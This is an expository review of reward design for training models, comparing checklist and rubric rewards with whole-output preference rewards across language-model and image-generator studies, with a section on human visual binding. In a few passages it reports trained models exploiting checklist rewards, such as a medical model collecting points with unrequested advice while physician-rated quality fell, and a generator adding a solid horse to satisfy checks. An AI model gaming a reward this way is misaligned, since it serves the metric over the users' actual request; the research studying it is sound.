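Checklists had their clearest advantage on FollowBench, a test with one to five constraints per prompt. They raised the share of fully correct answers by 3.9 points, while both reward models lowered it. On IFEval, the reward models lowered scores and checklists raised them by only 0.1 points, well within the variation the researchers saw between trained models. With IFEval's looser scoring, which forgives some formatting, checklists gained 2.3 points. All three signals helped on InFoBench, where ArmoRM finished only 0.6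 points behind checklists, so rewards based on overall preferences can evidently teach a model to meet more of a request's requirements.

Checklists helped most on requests with the most parts, raising FollowBench scores by 1.2 points on prompts with one constraint and 7.4 points on prompts with five. With ArmoRM, a preference reward, scores fell by 1.0 point at one constraint and 4.7 at five, as we would expect if preference rewards mainly struggle with combinations of constraints. With Skywork, another preference reward, scores fell by 7.8 points at one constraint but rose by 2.1 at five, so its overall loss needs another explanation.

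Results also depend on the test. InFoBench splits each instruction into separate questions, much as the training checklists do, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare whole answers. Skywork beat checklists by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but they nearly tied on Arena-Hard, with Skywork at 55.1% and checklists at 54.6%.

Checklist scores were also worse at predicting preferences. RewardBench tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two answers. Checklist scores trailed ArmoRM in three of its four categories, including safety (71.4% against 90.5%) and reasoning (88.5% against 97.3%), and led only on difficult chat questions. A signal can evidently be worse at predicting which answer people prefer but better at teaching a model to follow instructions.

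The results lend less support to the argument about exact checks. Without the verifier programs, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3% to 73.8%. But on format constraints, where programs ought to help most, removing them raised the score from 64.0% to 68.7%. The advantage of using both programs and a judge came from constraints on content, where the score was 66.4% with both, 55.2% without programs and 59.2% without the judge's scores. There is no obvious reason why programs that count words and commas would teach a model about content, so some of these differences may be noise. Programs can also be wrong, as in the Spanish example, where one gave the jumbled text full marks.

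Results depended on how the checklist was written. Training on lists that a model wrote directly from the instruction gave 72.8% on FollowBench, 2.5 points less than training on lists based on failures. On strict IFEval it gave 69.5%, below both the untrained model and the version trained with ArmoRM. Splitting a request into questions therefore does not guarantee a better training signal. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of what restating the instruction could teach it, while lists based on failures taught it something new.

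### The role of the larger judge

The checklist judge has about ten times as many parameters as the model it trained, and far more than either reward model. Perhaps the small model learned from a more capable judge, and the checklist made little difference.

Two controls make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the small model learned to imitate the large model's answers, it scored 64.1% on strict IFEval and 73.5% on InFoBench, well below its starting scores. The more direct control used the same judge, an almost identical prompt and the same 25 scores, but no checklist. The model trained this way scored 68.9% and 76.1%, again below the untrained model. The large judge therefore helped only when it had specific questions to answer.

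Still, whole-output judgment can take a stronger form than the control without a checklist. The judge rated each answer separately, so it could give both 100, as in the Spanish example, and show no preference. Asking which answer was better would have forced a choice. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that such comparisons are easier to make than absolute ratings and still provide a signal when absolute quality is unclear.

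The checklist judge also produces more scores per answer, 175 for a checklist of seven questions compared with 25 for the judge without a checklist. Grading the training data took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Using five scores per question instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, although the FollowBench gains became less consistent.

The experiment used existing reward models that hadn't been trained on people's preferences about these particular instructions. It shows that checklists yielded better training pairs than two good general-purpose reward models and one large judge with a general prompt. A reward model trained on careful comparisons between near misses might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

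Other projects have managed without a larger teacher. He et al., at Meta, trained Llama 4 Maverick with a verifier made from the same model. With an ordinary prompt, the verifier's answers to checklist questions agreed poorly with human experts' answers, scoring 0.515 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases. After training on the experts' item-by-item verdicts, it scored 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Using this verifier as the reward raised the share of AdvancedIF requests in which Maverick met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%.

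This removes the difference in size but introduces a different source of knowledge, since people had labelled answers to thousands of requests one criterion at a time. He and colleagues also didn't train a version on whole-answer preferences from the same experts, working with the same effort, which would have shown how much the splitting contributes.

Motwani and colleagues went further, using a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model they were training as the judge. It compares pairs of answers on one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, the method adds a criterion and gives it half the total weight so that averaging doesn't dilute its effect. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. In a separate automatic test, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, against 57.5% for a version trained on absolute scores from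 a fixed rubric. The method changes both the form of judgment and the schedule, so the gap can't be attributed to either change alone. Writing a good story is also a much looser goal than satisfying a list of constraints. Still, the results show that criterion-by-criterion judgments can improve a model without a stronger teacher.

### What later work on rubrics adds

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, help separate the effect of having a list from the effect of judging each item alone. They trained a model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the grading criteria. The model scored 23.9% when it was trained with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It scored 35.9% when the judge saw a rubric written for the question but still gave one rating for the whole answer. In this case the list helped by directing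 the judge's attention, without separate verdicts on its items.

Part of the gain came from extra knowledge, because the model that wrote the rubrics had seen reference answers. Rubrics written without them gave 32.0%, almost the same as the 31.7% from a judge that compared each answer with a reference and used no rubric. In the main experiments, one generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question, which supports basing the rubric on the particular request.

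Two projects also found gains with automatically graded rubrics. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on about 320 requests raised the number of validation answers that met every criterion from 21 to 30 out of 81 and made the answers a third shorter. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a large improvement on IFEval for the model Command R7B, using generated checklists and a language model's verdicts but no verifier programs, which is further evidence that such programs are useful but not essential.

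Rubrics, or lists of criteria, can even come from whole-output preferences. Liu and colleagues showed a language model the preferred and rejected answers to a request and asked it for criteria that explained the difference. They kept a rubric only if a judge using it reproduced at least half of the original preferences for that request, and they trained only on the pairs that the judge got right. This recovers some of the reasons that a preference label leaves out, but not reasons that never affected the choice.

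A checklist also misses anything its questions don't cover. The rewards tested in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) put most of their weight on items that require something to be present. Training raised success on those items by 15.0 points, but success on items that require something to be absent, such as "no commas", fell by 3.2. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more serious case in medical advice. Training on summed checklist items raised a model's coverage of detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its score on separate physician-written criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. A medical answer leaves a model much more room to collect points with unrequested advice than the kettle announcement does, with its five stated constraints and 80-word limit.

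## The view that the two signals should share the work

A checklist misses anything its questions don't cover, and a choice between two pictures doesn't show which requirement decided it. Advocates of the third position conclude that a generator needs both signals. Checks cover what the prompt states, such as the number of cups and the colour of the plate, while preferences cover what it leaves open, such as the lighting and whether the cups look solid enough to drink from.

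Some developers already divide the work this way. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one reward for visual quality and another that penalises images for omitting or contradicting what the user asked for, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) uses a similar pair. But the Qwen team trained both its rewards on human preference annotations, so sharing the work does not require a checklist. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), Ban, Xie and colleagues make the most detailed case for adding one.

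### Yes/no answers with weights fitted to preferences

The two signals can also meet inside a single reward model. For Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, annotators gave about 3 million yes/no answers about 48,000 images, and the researchers trained a vision-language model to answer the same 61 questions. The score is a weighted sum

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To find the weights, the researchers took 44,000 pairs of pictures that people had already compared and chose the values of w for which σ(R(A) − R(B)) best predicts the choices. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but anyone can read off how much each answer contributed to the score.

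That openness reduces accuracy only slightly. VisionReward predicts 81.7% of choices on the HPDv2 test set, between PickScore at 79.8% and HPSv2 at 83.3%. However, its 61 questions are the same for every image, so none of them covers a detail specific to one prompt, such as whether there are three cups. VisionReward also combines the answers in a weighted sum, so good answers about lighting can make up for a bad answer about whether the image matches the prompt.

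Xu and colleagues limit such trade-offs by keeping a training pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension, such as quality or match to the prompt. In a test on a video generator, training on pairs chosen by total score lowered the match to the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, while training with the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. Those scores came from VisionReward itself. A later method, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), writes its rules in plain language and uses preference data to both select and weight them.

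### Questions that depend on other questions

Ban and colleagues keep the two signals separate and write new questions for each prompt. Their prompts come from the company Arena's website, where users vote on images from competing models without knowing which model made which. The votes determine a public ranking.

A language model breaks each prompt into yes/no questions and lists which questions depend on which. The question of whether an object exists doesn't depend on any other. Questions about the object's colour and number depend on that question, and a question about a relation between two objects depends on the existence questions for both. A vision-language model then answers each question after the ones it depends on. If it answers no, every question that depends on that answer is skipped and counted as no. The faithfulness reward is the share of questions with the answer yes.

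Suppose the generator responds to the cup prompt with three red cups to the left of a blue bowl. If a question assumes there is a plate, a judge that answers each question separately may treat the bowl as the plate.

| Question | Depends on | Questions judged separately | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there cups? | – | yes | yes |
| 2. Is there a plate? | – | no | no |
| 3. Are there exactly three cups? | 1 | yes | yes |
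| 4. Are the cups red? | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5. Is the plate blue? | 2 | yes | no |
| 6. Are the cups to the left of the plate? | 1 and 2 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Without the graph, the picture with a bowl and no plate scores 0.83, the same as a picture with two red cups beside a blue plate, where only the count is wrong. With the graph, the two-cup picture still scores 0.83, but the bowl picture drops to 0.50. The graph also gives more weight to objects on which more questions depend. Leaving out the cups loses four of the six points, and leaving out the plate loses three. A wrong count loses only one, so a generator can still get most of the reward for a near miss.

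The judge makes mistakes too. The researchers had a person answer 1,810 such questions about 100 images, and Qwen3.5-27B, the judge they used in training, agreed with 91.9% of the answers. But the two best judges in the comparison, including Qwen3.5-27B, recognised only 81–85% of the failures the person had marked.

### Putting two rewards on one scale

The simplest way to combine a checklist score and a preference score is to add them. But reinforcement learning responds to differences within a group of pictures, so the score with the wider spread dominates the sum, whatever its importance. In this invented example, the checklist scores range from 0.67 to 1 and the preference scores from 20 to 22. The last two columns show how strongly training reinforces (positive) or discourages (negative) each picture.

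| Picture | Checklist | Preference | Add, then normalize | Normalize each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, dull light | 1.00 | 20.5 | −0.45 | +0.78 |
| Two cups, dull light | 0.83 | 20.0 | −1.34 | −1.26 |
| Two cups, warm light | 0.83 | 22.0 | +1.34 | +1.26 |
| Colours swapped, warm light | 0.67 | 21.5 | +0.45 | −0.78 |

Adding the raw scores makes the only correct picture less likely and the picture with swapped colours more likely. Applying Flow-GRPO's group normalization to each reward separately before adding them fixes this. The correct picture's checklist score becomes +1.41 and its preference score −0.63, for a total of +0.78. The total for the picture with swapped colours falls to −0.78.

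This procedure, group-decoupled normalization, comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models. Liu and colleagues were also concerned about losing information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each checked by two yes/no tests. If one answer passes both tests and the other fails both, normalizing the sum of the results gives +0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same values if the better answer passes only one test and the other still fails both. Normalizing the tests separately and then adding the results gives ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, separate normalization raised its average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

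Equal scales don't determine which signal takes priority, and in the table the attractive two-cup picture still gets the highest value. Giving the checklist more weight could change that, but Liu and colleagues found weights unreliable when one goal is much easier than the other. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, and halving the weight on length hardly changed how often it exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

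*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) applies the same idea to images, counting visual appeal only when CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the prompt passes a threshold. A rule that counted appeal only for a perfect checklist score would rank the correct cup picture first. But it would ignore appeal in every group without a fully correct picture, which for long prompts could be nearly every group.

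### What the combination achieved

Ban and colleagues trained two generators, SD3.5-M and the larger FLUX.1-dev, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. On SD3.5-M, training on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33% and cut faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% without improving either preference score.

Training FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the only reward lowered faithfulness by 1.1%. Training with only the checklist raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training with both rewards, normalized separately, raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. These percentages are relative to the starting scores. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so a 33% rise in one preference score can't be compared with a 3.5% rise in another.

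Surprisingly, training on faithfulness and PickScore together improved faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone. PickScore may have kept the pictures clear enough for the judge to recognise their contents. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers checked the stability of their comparisons by generating new images, not by training new models.

They also tested the trained generators on a separate benchmark that shares the paper's name. Its 310 prompts average about 430 words and 31 questions each. The table gives the share of those questions that each version passed. For SD3.5-M, it also shows how often an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred the trained version's pictures to the untrained one's on 1,000 ordinary prompts.

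| Training reward | SD3.5-M: wins against untrained | SD3.5-M: questions passed | FLUX.1-dev: questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| PickScore | 52.2% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| Four preference rewards together | 38.2% | 32.2% | 46.1% |
| Checklist and PickScore | 60.9% | 40.5% | 52.9% |

The four-reward ensemble adds UnifiedReward-2.0, a vision-language model meant to judge both beauty and faithfulness, to the three preference rewards in the table. The ensemble did worse than PickScore alone on SD3.5-M, so the gain from the checklist doesn't come from using more rewards alone. The researchers suggest that combining the four rewards strengthened their shared bias towards good looks.

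To check the AI judge, the researchers asked people to choose between pictures from the combined version of SD3.5-M and pictures from six alternatives, without showing them the judge's verdict. The combined version won 64.1% of 1,899 votes. Its share was highest against ImageReward (95.5%) and lowest against PickScore (56.2%) and the untrained model (55.9%). The researchers collected more votes on the untrained model because that comparison was close at first, and adding votes after seeing early results can make a chance difference look real. Even so, 425 wins in 760 votes would be very unlikely if people had no preference. Because people chose the better picture overall, the votes confirm that they like the combined version's pictures but not that those pictures satisfy more of each prompt.

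### Which parts of the recipe mattered

The researchers also trained SD3.5-M with several variants of the recipe. They reported the AI judge's overall verdict and used keywords to extract a separate verdict on faithfulness from its written reasoning. The extraction failed for 30–40% of judgments, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Alternative | Original recipe wins overall | Original recipe wins on faithfulness |
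|---|---|---|
| Same questions without the graph | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| Fifteen general questions for every prompt | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| Questions about content and beauty, without PickScore | 51.7% | 39.7% |
| Flat list of both kinds of question, without PickScore, modelled on RubricRL | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| Raw rewards added together | 51.3% | 42.8% |

The graph and the prompt-specific questions helped on both measures. Normalizing the two signals separately won only slightly overall, and the raw sum did better on faithfulness. The checklist scores probably varied more than PickScore's in these runs, the reverse of the cup example, so normalizing gave PickScore more influence. The versions trained only on questions also beat the original recipe on faithfulness, and Ban and colleagues accordingly call their recipe a "sweet-spot trade-off". It is the better choice for someone who wants a picture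 people will like, but perhaps not for someone who needs every stated requirement met.

### Arena rank and faithfulness

Ban and colleagues also argue that a high rank on Arena's public leaderboard does not predict faithfulness. They tested eleven commercial systems on the 310 hard prompts. The last two columns rank these systems against each other.

| System | Questions passed | Rank by faithfulness | Rank by Arena votes |
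|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 84.9% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 79.6% | 3 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 78.7% | 4 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 76.8% | 5.5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 76.8% | 5.5 | 4 |
| GPT Image 1 | 72.2% | 7 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 68.0% | 8 | 6 |
| Imagen 4 | 65.9% | 9 | 8 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 60.9% | 10 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 52.3% | 11 | 11 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. The correlation between Arena rank and faithfulness is about 0.65, so Arena rank predicts faithfulness, though imperfectly. Recraft V4 and HunyuanImage 3.0 account for most of the mismatch, and without them the correlation is about 0.89. With only eleven systems, the 0.65 estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

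The two rankings also use different prompts. The benchmark uses unusually long and demanding ones, while the leaderboard covers everything users type. Arena has written that a single global leaderboard "no longer captures the full picture", and gives the example of a model that ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. Votes on the benchmark's 310 prompts would show more clearly whether voters overlook missing details.

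Six of the paper's nine authors list Arena as an affiliation. The company has an interest in benchmarks built from its data, although criticism of its main leaderboard doesn't obviously serve that interest.

### A second test on stronger generators

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They trained a 27-billion-parameter preference model on about 5 million Arena votes, over four times as many comparisons as in HPDv3. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator to the untrained one.

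| Training reward | FLUX.2-dev | Ideogram-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | – |
| Both | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| Both, plus checks for unwanted content | 64.2% | 55.3% |

On FLUX.2-dev, combining the two signals clearly beat using either alone. Training only on preferences made the pictures less faithful than the untrained model's, and they got worse as training went on. Training only on the checklist washed out detail.

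A checklist that rewards the presence of requested things encourages a generator to add objects that make those things easier to recognise. When one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the trained model put a solid wooden horse on the table. The researchers therefore added questions about unwanted content (last row), but applied them only to prompts that call for strict adherence. Applying them to every prompt lowered the FLUX.2-dev figure from 64.2% to 60.5%.

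The Ideogram-4 results are less certain. All of its runs included an extra reward for rendering text, and a second AI judge, GPT-5.4, gave the combination without the added checks 57.9%, compared with 40.1% from the first judge. Votes from Arena's users provide a better test of the full recipe. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190, and to 1,202 after further refinements. The final rating corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 53%. This follow-up's authors are all affiliated with Arena, whose leaderboard supplied the votes.

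### What the other two positions can reply

Defenders of whole-output judgments can point out that preferences didn't always harm faithfulness. PickScore alone raised the share of questions passed on the hard prompts for both SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev. More votes also helped in the follow-up. With the checks unchanged, the generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, and 64.2% when it was trained on the full set. Better-designed comparisons might help further, such as the pairs Su and colleagues add, which show one image with two different prompts. The reward for following the prompt could also come from human preferences, as it does for Qwen-Image-2.0. But the result of the follow-up's preference-only run is hard to attribute to a shortage of data, since 5 million votes still left the generator less faithful than before.

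Those who favour decomposition can argue in reply that the preference signal dilutes the signal that matters for a specification. The version of SD3.5-M trained on questions about both content and beauty lost to the combined recipe by only 51.7% to 48.3% overall, and beat it by about 60% to 40% on faithfulness. *PromptRL* (2026) reported a similar drop on simpler prompts, where a generator trained only on GenEval's checks scored 97% and one trained on several rewards together scored 93%. The follow-up also improved on the two-signal recipe mainly by adding more questions.

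However, the version that used questions about beauty needed roughly ten times as much computation as PickScore. A few general questions may not be enough to replace preferences either. In the medical experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a question about whether the answer was appropriate raised the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

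## Whether people notice wrong attributes, counts and relations when they judge a whole

A generator can learn to draw three cups from choices between whole pictures only if raters notice the number of cups and let it affect their choices. Psychologists have found many situations in which people see the parts of a scene correctly but misjudge how they fit together. Much of that work showed people letters and shapes for a fraction of a second, so the findings don't apply directly to someone comparing two pictures at leisure.

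### How attention joins features

Feature integration theory is the best-known theory of binding in human vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the brain first registers simple features, such as red or vertical, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. It represents colours and shapes separately at this stage, so the red in a scene is not yet linked to the cups. Attention then moves from place to place and joins the features at each location into an object.

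If people can't attend to each object, they may wrongly combine features from different objects. Someone looking at a red cup and a blue plate, for example, may see a blue cup. Treisman and Gelade called such errors illusory conjunctions. Expectations prevent some of them, so we are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky even when our attention is elsewhere. But expectations help little with the cup prompt, because cups and plates come in any colour.

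To test the theory, Treisman and Gelade timed six people as they decided whether a target was among the 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters on a card. In one condition the target was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature distinguished it from the green Xs and brown Ts around it. In the other it was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts.

| Target | Extra time per letter, target present | Extra time per letter, target absent |
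|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S (one feature) | 3 ms | 25 ms |
| Green T (a combination) | 29 ms | 67 ms |

Extra letters hardly delayed people looking for a single feature when it was present. When they looked for a green T, which combines a color and a shape, each extra letter added time, and it added more than twice as much when there was no green T to find. We would expect roughly this ratio if people check letters one at a time, at about 60 milliseconds each, and stop when they find the target, which on average happens halfway through. With only one letter on the card, the combination took no longer than a single feature. Two volunteers practiced searching for the green T for 1,664 trials and still slowed down with every added letter.

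People also missed combinations in a second experiment, where the researchers made the colours and shapes harder to tell apart. Participants knew what they were looking for, but failed to find the target on 20.7% of the cards where it appeared among 36 letters. That figure excludes two people who missed even more.

The strict version of the theory, in which people check one item at a time, has not held up well. Pashler (1987) argued from search experiments that people take in one clump of items at a time. Treisman later accepted that search is much faster when the features are very distinct, especially for combinations of colour and size. Red and blue are very distinct, so a rater should need little time to check for red cups and a blue plate.

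### Illusory conjunctions

In 1982 Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested what happens when people can't attend to each object in turn. One of their displays, which Treisman describes in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, showed coloured letters and two black digits for about 200 milliseconds. Participants first reported the digits, which forced them to spread their attention, and then named any letters they had seen and their colours. They reported a letter in another letter's colour on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination.

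Some of those errors must have been guesses. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, explain how another of the 1982 experiments accounted for guessing. Four shapes appeared between two digits, each shape in its own colour, and a marker then showed which shape to describe. A participant who was guessing would sometimes name a colour that wasn't in the display, so the frequency of those errors shows how much guessing there was. Participants named another shape's colour or form more often than guessing could explain, but only when they also had to do the digit task.

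Treisman and Schmidt took this as evidence that binding requires attention, but without the digits, participants also knew in advance where the relevant shape would appear. Navon and Ehrlich (1995) point out in *Illusory conjunctions* that the two conditions also differed in how long the display lasted and how soon participants could report what they saw.

Henderson and McClelland add that most of the illusory conjunctions in later studies occurred between items placed very close together. Away from the centre of gaze, such items interfere with each other and are hard to identify, an effect called crowding. These errors can occur even with long exposures and no second task. Errors between items further apart are harder to produce, and several of their first attempts failed. The effect disappeared in one experiment when participants reported the letter before the digits, and shrank in a later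 experiment, so some apparent errors of perception may be errors of memory.

Other recent work supports a looser version of the original idea. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* (2019) describes attention as selecting a region. If the region is too large to isolate one object, people seem to pick features at random from everything inside it.

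Moving their eyes between two pictures probably doesn't make raters mix up the pictures' features, even though each movement shifts the whole image on the retina. In *The eye that binds*, Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) showed people pairs of letters for 20 milliseconds, before, during or after an eye movement. Participants reported an R more often when they saw P and Q, whose parts can form an R, than when they saw P and B, whose parts can't. In most conditions, eye movements didn't make such errors more common.

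### Memory, counting and position

Someone comparing two pictures has to remember one while looking at the other. Fallon, Mattiesing and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention*, showed 83 young adults two coloured arrows for two seconds, then asked them to reproduce the direction of the arrow of a given colour. Participants sometimes gave the other arrow's direction, a mistake called a swap error, which is the memory equivalent of an illusory conjunction.

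Such swaps became more common when a second pair of arrows appeared during the delay and participants had to ignore it. Trials with the same delay but no second pair produced fewer swaps, so the longer wait did not cause the increase. Swaps did not increase when participants had to remember the second pair instead of the first. Participants in this experiment could not look back at the arrows, but a rater with both pictures on the screen can look back at them. Swaps are more likely to affect judgments when an interface shows one picture at a time, or when a rater reads long texts one after the other.

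People can usually tell at a glance how many objects there are, up to about four, but have to count larger groups. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, cites similar estimates for how many moving objects people can track and how many items they can hold in visual memory, though she notes that some researchers doubt there is a fixed number. A rater who looks at the cups in the cup prompt should therefore see at once that there are two instead of three. If the prompt had asked for nine cups, a picture with eight would look right to anyone who didn't count them.

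The evidence on spatial relations is less direct. Treisman concluded that when people spread their attention over a scene, they can tell which features are present but not how they are arranged. For example, a patch of tilted Ts stands out clearly from upright Ts, but a patch of Ls does not, because Ls have the same horizontal and vertical lines as upright Ts in a different arrangement.

In another experiment, participants saw a brief display and reported which of two targets it contained, an orange letter or an H, and where the target was. Even when they placed it more than one square from its true position, they identified it correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. So people can know that something is present without knowing where it is. These experiments used small shapes and short exposures, and they didn't test whether people notice spatial relations between objects,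 such as a cup to the left of a plate.

### Peripheral vision and difficult decisions

Rosenholtz explains many of these failures without assuming that attention binds features. People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Peripheral vision preserves a good deal of information about a scene but loses the details needed for some tasks, especially in clutter. On this view, searching for a green T is slow partly because letters in peripheral vision look jumbled until the eyes move close to them.

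Rosenholtz applies the same reasoning to change blindness, the difficulty of noticing a difference between two versions of a photograph that alternate with a blank screen between them. She and her colleagues sorted such photographs by how long people took to find the change. They then told observers what would change and where, and measured how close to the change the observers had to look to see it. Some easy changes were visible ten degrees from the centre of gaze, about the width of a fist at arm's length. Observers had to look much closer to see the hard ones, although they knew about the change and were presumably attending to it.

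Peripheral vision can't explain everything, so Rosenholtz also proposes a limit on how complex a decision people can make at one time. In her view, tracking several moving objects is hard because it requires a complicated decision. She didn't develop her theory to explain picture ratings, but it suggests why "Which picture is better?" may be a hard question. For the cup prompt, a careful answer involves checking six requirements in each picture and judging how attractive each one is, while "Are there three cups?" requires only one simple decision.

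A more recent experiment shows that wrong combinations can also last for several seconds. In *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, Crayen, Treue and Esghaei (2024) asked 18 people to keep their eyes on the centre of a screen full of red and green dots, some moving up and others down. Participants continuously reported which way the dots of one colour were moving at the right-hand edge.

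When the dots of that colour moved the same way in the centre as at the edge, participants were right 69% of the time. This fell to 56% when the centre gave no clue and to 44% when it showed the opposite combination. A narrow gap between the two areas raised the last figure to 52%. Crayen and colleagues conclude that the visual system imposes the central combination on the edge, which blurry peripheral vision alone would not explain. The effect depends on people not looking directly at the dots they are judging, so seconds of viewing don't guarantee that they will pair colour and motion correctly unless they look in the right place.

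Under both theories, people can bind an object's features correctly once they look at the object and attend to it. For picture ratings, this shared claim matters more than the dispute between the theories.

### From flashed letters to picture ratings

Raters have much more time than participants in these experiments. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 108,000 judgments of generated pictures from 40 people, who spent 2,675 hours on them. They averaged 89 seconds per judgment, more than 400 times as long as a 200-millisecond display. Even with the 67 milliseconds per item from the search for a green T, checking that none of four objects has a particular combination of colour and shape would take about two thirds of a second. People who click on pictures for fun may decide faster than paid raters, but their viewing time isn't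 limited to a fifth of a second and they don't have to memorise digits while they look. So the laboratory results give no reason to think that raters can't see a white plate where the prompt asked for a blue one.

The effort of checking may carry over. The cup prompt has six atoms, so comparing two pictures fully takes twelve checks. The hard prompts that Ban and colleagues used average 31 questions each, so a full comparison takes an average of 62 checks. The effort is more obvious with text, because nobody can see at a glance whether an announcement has 80 words or 85. A rater asked only for a favourite can stop after noticing that one picture has better light.

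This last step is an inference. The vision experiments show that checking combinations takes time and attention, but none tested whether people skip the checks when they have unlimited time to choose between pictures. Raters might check carefully because they find it interesting, or because a wrong picture irritates them.

If raters do skip checks, how much information is lost depends on which ones they skip. Suppose a share c of raters checks the number of cups and chooses the correct picture, while the others decide by something unrelated to the count. The correct picture then wins

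50% + c/2

of the comparisons. If 20% of raters check, it wins 60%, the kind of weak preference that defenders of whole-output judgments expect large datasets to reveal. If only 5% check, it wins 52.5%, and detecting the preference takes about 16 times as many comparisons.

More data does not help with an error that practically everyone misses, such as a missing ninth cup in a crowded cupboard. Then c is zero, and people's choices provide no information about the count. Another problem arises if people examine attractive pictures less critically, because the near misses they overlook will then tend to be the attractive ones.

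### Four ways of rating the same pictures

Gecko, the project of Wiles and colleagues, offers the closest thing to a direct test among the studies discussed here. They generated pictures with four models (Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5) for about 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts tested particular skills, such as counting or colour, and the other half came from existing datasets. Three people rated each picture or pair with each of these methods:

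- **Overall rating:** how consistent is the picture with the prompt, from 1 to 5?
- **Word by word:** which words of the prompt does the picture fail to match?
- **Questions:** a list of questions about the picture, which a language model derived from the prompt.
- **Side by side:** which of two pictures is more consistent with the prompt?

Raters could also answer "unsure". In all four methods they judged only how well the picture matched the prompt, whereas Pick-a-Pic users chose the picture they liked better. Gecko is therefore a favourable test of whole judgments, because its raters didn't have to weigh a missing cup against good lighting.

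The table shows agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figures are averages over the four generators or, for the side-by-side method, over their six possible pairs.

| Method | Skill prompts | Prompts from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Word by word | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Overall rating | 0.58 | 0.64 |
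| Side by side | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Raters agreed more when they judged parts than when they judged wholes, and they agreed least when they compared two pictures, which is how most preference data is collected. Part of the difference may be unavoidable. When two pictures match the prompt equally well, raters have no right answer to agree on, whereas "Is there a dog?" has a right answer for each picture. High agreement also doesn't show that raters are accurate, because three people who all miss the same error still agree.

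Individual ratings show another reason for the disagreement. Three people gave a picture for the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat" 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. All three evidently thought something was wrong, but they differed on how much it mattered. A picture of a giraffe in a field matched its prompt completely, yet one rater took off a point, perhaps because it was in shades of grey. A single overall score combines what raters noticed with how heavily they penalised it, so readers can't separate the two.

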